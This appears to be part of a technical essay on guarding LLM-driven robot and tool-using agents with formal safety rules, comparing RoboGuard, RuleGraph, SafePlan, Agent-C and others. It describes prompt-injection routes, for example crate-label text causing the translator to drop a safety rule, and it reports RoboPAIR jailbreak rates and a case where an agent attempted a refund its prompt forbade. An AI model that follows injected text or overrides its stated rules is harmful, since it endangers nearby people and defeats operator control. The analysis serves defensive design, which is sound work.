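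The program has to parse each formula separately before joining them, because joining them as text can change what the rule applies to. Suppose the operator asks for either of two deliveries and the translator correctly writes `F d ∨ F e`. Pasting `∧ G(p → ¬b)` onto the end gives `F d ∨ F e ∧ G(p → ¬b)`. Under the usual convention, ∧ binds more tightly than ∨, so the rule applies only to the second delivery, and a robot that makes the first can take crate 1 through an occupied bay.

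### The same design in PDDL

In PDDL, the translator writes only the `:goal` clause, and the fixed rule goes in the domain file:

```
(:constants bay - place)
(:constraints
  (always (forall (?r - robot ?p - person)
    (not (and (at ?r bay) (at ?p bay))))))
```

This version covers every robot and every person, so the staff don't have to edit it when someone new starts. It gives the same guarantee as the LTL version, whatever the goal is. For planners that don't support constraints, Bonassi and colleagues' method moves the rule into the action preconditions, which are also in the domain file.

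The program that assembles the files should parse the translator's reply and accept only a single goal expression. A reply that also contained an `:init` section could delete the fact that a person is in the bay, so the initial state has to come from the robot's sensors. The staff should also plan the crate job with a person in the bay to check that the planner enforces the constraint. If it does, it will return a six-step plan through the corridor instead of a four-step plan.

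### What the rule doesn't cover

Neither sending crate 2 to the exit nor leaving gate 2 open afterwards breaks a rule about the bay. The warehouse could add a rule about gate 2, but an attacker would then look for a harm that nobody had listed.

Rules for a single job also remain exposed to adversarial text. "Leave gate 1 closed" may apply only to this delivery, so the translator has to handle it, and text on a crate label could still cause the translator to omit it. If operators keep repeating such a request, the warehouse can make it a standing rule.

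The proof also depends on p and b having their intended meanings, so tampering with the name table or domain file can make a correct rule ineffective.

A technician may have to stand beside the robot while it charges, which the fixed rule forbids. The earlier formula `G(p → (¬b ∨ k))` allows this while k is true, meaning that a supervisor has given clearance. But k has to be set by something like a key switch. If the translator could set k after reading "the supervisor has approved this", a stranger's text could switch off the rule.

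### When no plan satisfies both

Suppose gate 1 has jammed and a person is in the bay. No plan can deliver the crate without breaking the bay rule, so the system needs a fallback. Some planners look for the plan that breaks the fewest or least important rules. If such a planner ranks the delivery above the bay rule, it will choose a route through the bay, and an attacker could cause this by adding a condition that conflicts with the rule. To preserve the guarantee, the fallback has to give up the task and keep the safety rules.

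Existing systems mostly keep safety rules out of the translation step. *Plug in the Safety Chip*, by Yang, Raman and colleagues, reports three tests in which the task contradicted the safety rules. Their system stopped before reaching an unsafe state, while two agents without it kept trying to finish the task.

But stopping isn't always safe. A robot that halts in front of an emergency exit blocks it, and one that halts in the charging bay breaks the bay rule as soon as somebody walks in. The fallback should therefore be a short plan, such as returning to dock A by a free route, which the warehouse can also write and test in advance.

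### Rules written before the robot starts

The Safety Chip by Yang and colleagues applies fixed rules to a language model agent that chooses actions one at a time. A designer states each rule in plain language, GPT-4 translates it into LTL, and an expert checks the result. A program joins the formulas with "and" and turns them into an automaton, which the system uses to check each action the agent proposes. If an action would break a rule, the system blocks it and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can choose another.

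A language model still translates the rules here, but it does so before the job and without reading any crate labels. The experiments, which show how much the expert's check contributes, used 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. "Room rules" set the order in which the robot entered rooms, and "object rules" covered things like closing the fridge.

| Agent | Room rules: tasks completed | Room rules: obeyed | Object rules: tasks completed | Object rules: obeyed |
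|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Putting the rules in the prompt gave weak protection even without an attacker. On a Spot robot, an agent with more than five rules in its prompt never obeyed them all. The Safety Chip scored 100%, but the automaton that blocks actions also defines what counts as a violation, so a rule that the experts had approved by mistake would not have lowered the score. Yang and colleagues also assume that the system always knows which propositions are true.

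SELP, the voting system by Wu and colleagues, also blocks actions with an automaton, but it builds the automaton from the translated user command. If every translation omits the bay rule, the automaton doesn't enforce it.

Blocking the next bad action may be too late if the robot is already moving fast. A shield avoids this by looking ahead. Rodríguez and Sánchez, in *SafeTap*, compute one for a simulated four-legged robot from LTL rules such as "on slippery ground, speed stays at level 3 or below". Their synthesis program assumes that any permitted terrain, slope or obstacle can appear at each step, and finds a safe response to every case. A language model turns commands into actions without access to the rules, and the shield replaces an action only when the rules require it.

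Across 480 simulated runs of 1,000 steps, the robot broke the rules 495 times when people gave the commands and 560 times when a language model did. With the shield, it never broke them. Odd commands that had nothing to do with walking caused 123 violations in another 160 runs, and none with the shield. The shield changed about 7% of actions in those runs, and the robot's average speed fell from 11.0 to 7.1 on a scale that goes up to 15. Looking up the shield's response took about 0.1 milliseconds. The paper also reports less than 4 milliseconds for each call to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seems far too short, so its timings may be unreliable.

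A shield's guarantee depends on its assumptions about the surroundings. Rodríguez and Sánchez give the example of assuming that a slope changes by at most two levels per step. Their simulator kept to that limit, so the tests don't show what would happen if a real slope changed faster.

In the warehouse, a shield for `G(p → ¬b)` would keep the robot out of the bay altogether unless the shield's model included a warning that a person was coming, such as a signal from a sensor far enough from the door to give the robot time to leave.

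Fixed rules also work for software agents, which call tools instead of moving. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, in which developers write rules about the order of tool calls. Before each call, a solver checks whether the sequence of calls, including the new one, complies. On customer-service tasks, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed while complying also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. If Agent-C can't find a compliant call within its limit, it returns an error.

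In one test, a customer insisted on a refund to the wrong account, and Claude attempted it even though its prompt prohibited it. Agent-C's rule compares the requested account with the one in the order's record, so nothing the customer writes can affect the comparison. The bay rule should likewise take p from a sensor, not from a description that somebody could influence.

Agent-C is less effective at enforcing rules that require a later action, such as closing every file the agent opens. If the agent tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error but doesn't close the file. A monitor in the warehouse would have the same problem with "close every gate you open", because a monitor that only blocks actions can't close a gate. A planner given the rule in its specification would add the closing step to its plan.

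### Rules written for each scene

People can list most of a warehouse's hazards in advance, but a robot in a home or an office may encounter a wet floor, a hammer or a blocked fire exit that nobody mentioned. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025) presents RoboGuard, which was built for such places. People write general rules, such as "do not harm anyone", and a language model translates them into LTL for the scene in front of the robot.

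RoboGuard works in two stages:

1. A language model reads the general rules, a description of the robot's functions and a map of nearby places and objects. It reasons step by step about each rule and writes LTL constraints. If somebody is standing in a region, it might write `G(!goto(region))`, which forbids driving there. A program joins all the constraints with "and".
2. A separate planner, also a language model, proposes a list of actions. A program runs that list through an automaton built from the constraints. If the list complies, the robot may execute it. Otherwise, RoboGuard returns the safety formula alone.

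The paper describes the second stage as following the user's wishes as far as safety allows, but the printed algorithm accepts or rejects the whole plan, so it doesn't keep the safe part of a request that is only partly unsafe.

The rule-writing model's prompt, as printed in the paper, doesn't include the user's instruction, so a user can't use that instruction to make the model drop a rule. But a stranger might influence the model through the map. One of the robot's functions asks a vision-language model about an object and can update the map with the result. If that result included the words on a crate label, they could reach the rule-writing model. None of the tests covered this, though Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures.

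In the tests, a hostile user sent the planner, which was based on GPT-4o, 70 requests for seven kinds of harm, including hitting a person and blocking an emergency exit, in three kinds of simulated environments. The main attack was RoboPAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the robot's planner accepts it.

| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
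|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed fictional framing | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared without access to RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, sees whether RoboGuard accepts each plan | not tested | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, sees the decisions and the map | not tested | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR, sees the decisions and the constraints | not tested | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR, sees everything | not tested | 5.2% |

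An attacker with more time might raise the rate above 5.2%, since RoboPAIR had only five rounds to improve each request. On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR produced an unsafe plan for all 35 requests without RoboGuard and for none with it. With only 35 requests, the true rate with RoboGuard could still be as high as about 8%, at the 95% confidence level.

RoboGuard allowed all the harmless tasks, but these were mostly easy requests, such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs, so they don't show whether it would block useful work near people. For example, a constraint that keeps the robot away from every occupied region would stop it from handing somebody a parcel.

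Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage enforces the constraints it receives, whatever plan the planner proposes. The failures therefore came from missing or wrong constraints. In the office-building tests, removing the step-by-step reasoning raised the share of successful attacks from 4.3% to 12.8%. Also making the model's output more random raised it to 25.7%.

For the bay rule, the fixed formula `G(p → ¬b)` covers both an empty and an occupied bay. RoboGuard's model writes constraints scene by scene, so it would have to identify the person on the map, write a constraint against entering the bay, and omit it from the next set of constraints once the person had left. It could make a mistake each time it receives a new map.

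### A retest by a rival team

In October 2026, Taheri and colleagues compared RoboGuard with RuleGraph, their own planner, whose language-model components receive different inputs. They tested both on RoboGuard's 70 harmful requests and on 97 longer household instructions of their own, most of which combined harmless jobs with one harmful step. They counted an instruction as handled correctly only if the plan completed every harmless part and no harmful one, or if the system refused an instruction that had no harmless part.

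| System | Attacks that succeeded, RoboGuard's requests | Attacks that succeeded, household instructions | Handled correctly, household instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.57% | 100% | 0% |
| RoboGuard | 5.71% | 9.28% | 16.49% |
| SafePlan | 2.86% | 5.15% | 19.59% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 0% | 83.51% |

RoboGuard's 5.71% failure rate represents four failures in 70, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 14%. That range includes the original 2.3%, so the retest doesn't contradict the first trial. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's constraints and reasoning, the rate rose to 10%. RoboGuard's low score for handling household instructions correctly is unsurprising, since it can only accept or reject a whole plan.

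Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard to a wrong LTL specification. One instruction asked the robot to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open. The rule-writing model produced `G(!switchoff(oven))`, which forbade switching the oven off, so the dangerous plan complied. Formal checking made no difference because the automaton correctly enforced a formula that was already wrong.

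Another instruction asked the robot to take a carbon monoxide detector off its outlet. RoboGuard's constraints forbade switching the detector off but not removing it. They also required the detector, once the robot had picked it up, to end up on a closet shelf, which was what the attacker wanted.

That second constraint is puzzling if the rule-writing model never received the instruction. The model might have added the closet shelf as a destination based on the map alone, but it seems more likely that it received the instruction or the proposed plan. The retest paper doesn't state what text the model was given. If that text included the instruction, the retest removed the separation that is supposed to protect RoboGuard, and the household results could exaggerate RoboGuard's weakness.

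The paper also doesn't state which general rules RoboGuard used for the household tasks. Its original three were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas, and none of them mentions leaving an appliance in a dangerous state. RuleGraph's six principles include one against creating or ignoring hazards, so the comparison may have favoured RuleGraph. The RuleGraph team also designed the household instructions to expose weaknesses in defences that judge a request as a whole. But both teams attribute RoboGuard's failures to wrong constraints, so that explanation is better supported than the reported rates.

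### When the attacker's goal becomes the specification

SafePlan, which Ike Obi and colleagues published in 2025, fails differently. According to Taheri and colleagues, it first screens the request for danger. It then writes conditions that must hold before, during and after the task, generates a plan, and checks the plan against those conditions. In the detector example, all three screening layers accepted the request as a routine audit, and the later stages adopted moving the detector as the goal. The plan passed the final check because it met the specification, which contained no safety condition for the detector.

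Every SafePlan check after the screening relies on a specification derived from the attacker's request. A fixed rule such as "the detector stays on its outlet" would not have come from that request at all, so it would have stopped the plan even after the screening failed.

RuleGraph tries to remove the harmful part of a request and complete the rest. It splits the instruction into sub-tasks, labels each one legitimate or not, and builds a goal from the legitimate ones. It then writes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule and merges the plans in stages until one satisfies every rule. Using a single plan for all the rules instead let 2.06% of attacks through and reduced correct handling from 83.51% to 67.01%. In a separate test, RuleGraph completed all 40 harmless instructions. On RoboGuard's requests, no attack succeeded against RuleGraph, even when the attacker could see its internal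 decisions.

RuleGraph offers no formal guarantee, because its rules are in plain language and a language model judges whether a plan obeys them. No attack succeeded in 97 household instructions, but the true success rate could still be about 3%. The attacker with inside knowledge tried only RoboGuard's requests, which contain no harmless tasks that could disguise a harmful one.

Before planning, RuleGraph also removes any rule that would make a legitimate sub-task impossible. If the model wrongly labels a harmful sub-task as legitimate, this step could remove the rule that forbids it. No attack succeeded this way in the tests, but a warehouse shouldn't let a model decide whether to drop the bay rule for a delivery.

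### Combining fixed and scene-written rules

A robot can use both kinds of rule if a program joins them:

`fixed rules ∧ scene rules ∧ task`

For the same reason as before, the combination implies the fixed rules whatever the other two parts contain. If the model-written rules do not cover a hazard, the robot lacks that extra protection but still obeys the bay rule.

A wrong scene rule can still do harm. In the oven example, a scene rule against switching off the oven would conflict with a fixed rule that the oven must be off when nobody is in the kitchen. The system should then drop the scene rule and alert somebody. If the scene rules conflict only with the task, it should drop the task. Scene rules should only prohibit actions, not demand new ones, because a demand that an object end up somewhere is really a task. This limit would have excluded the closet-shelf constraint, but not the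 one about the oven.

An attacker can also use scene rules to stop the robot. Suppose a false "wet floor" sign leads the rule-writing model to close the corridor while a person is in the bay. Both routes to dock B are then closed, and crate 1 stays at dock A until somebody checks the floor.
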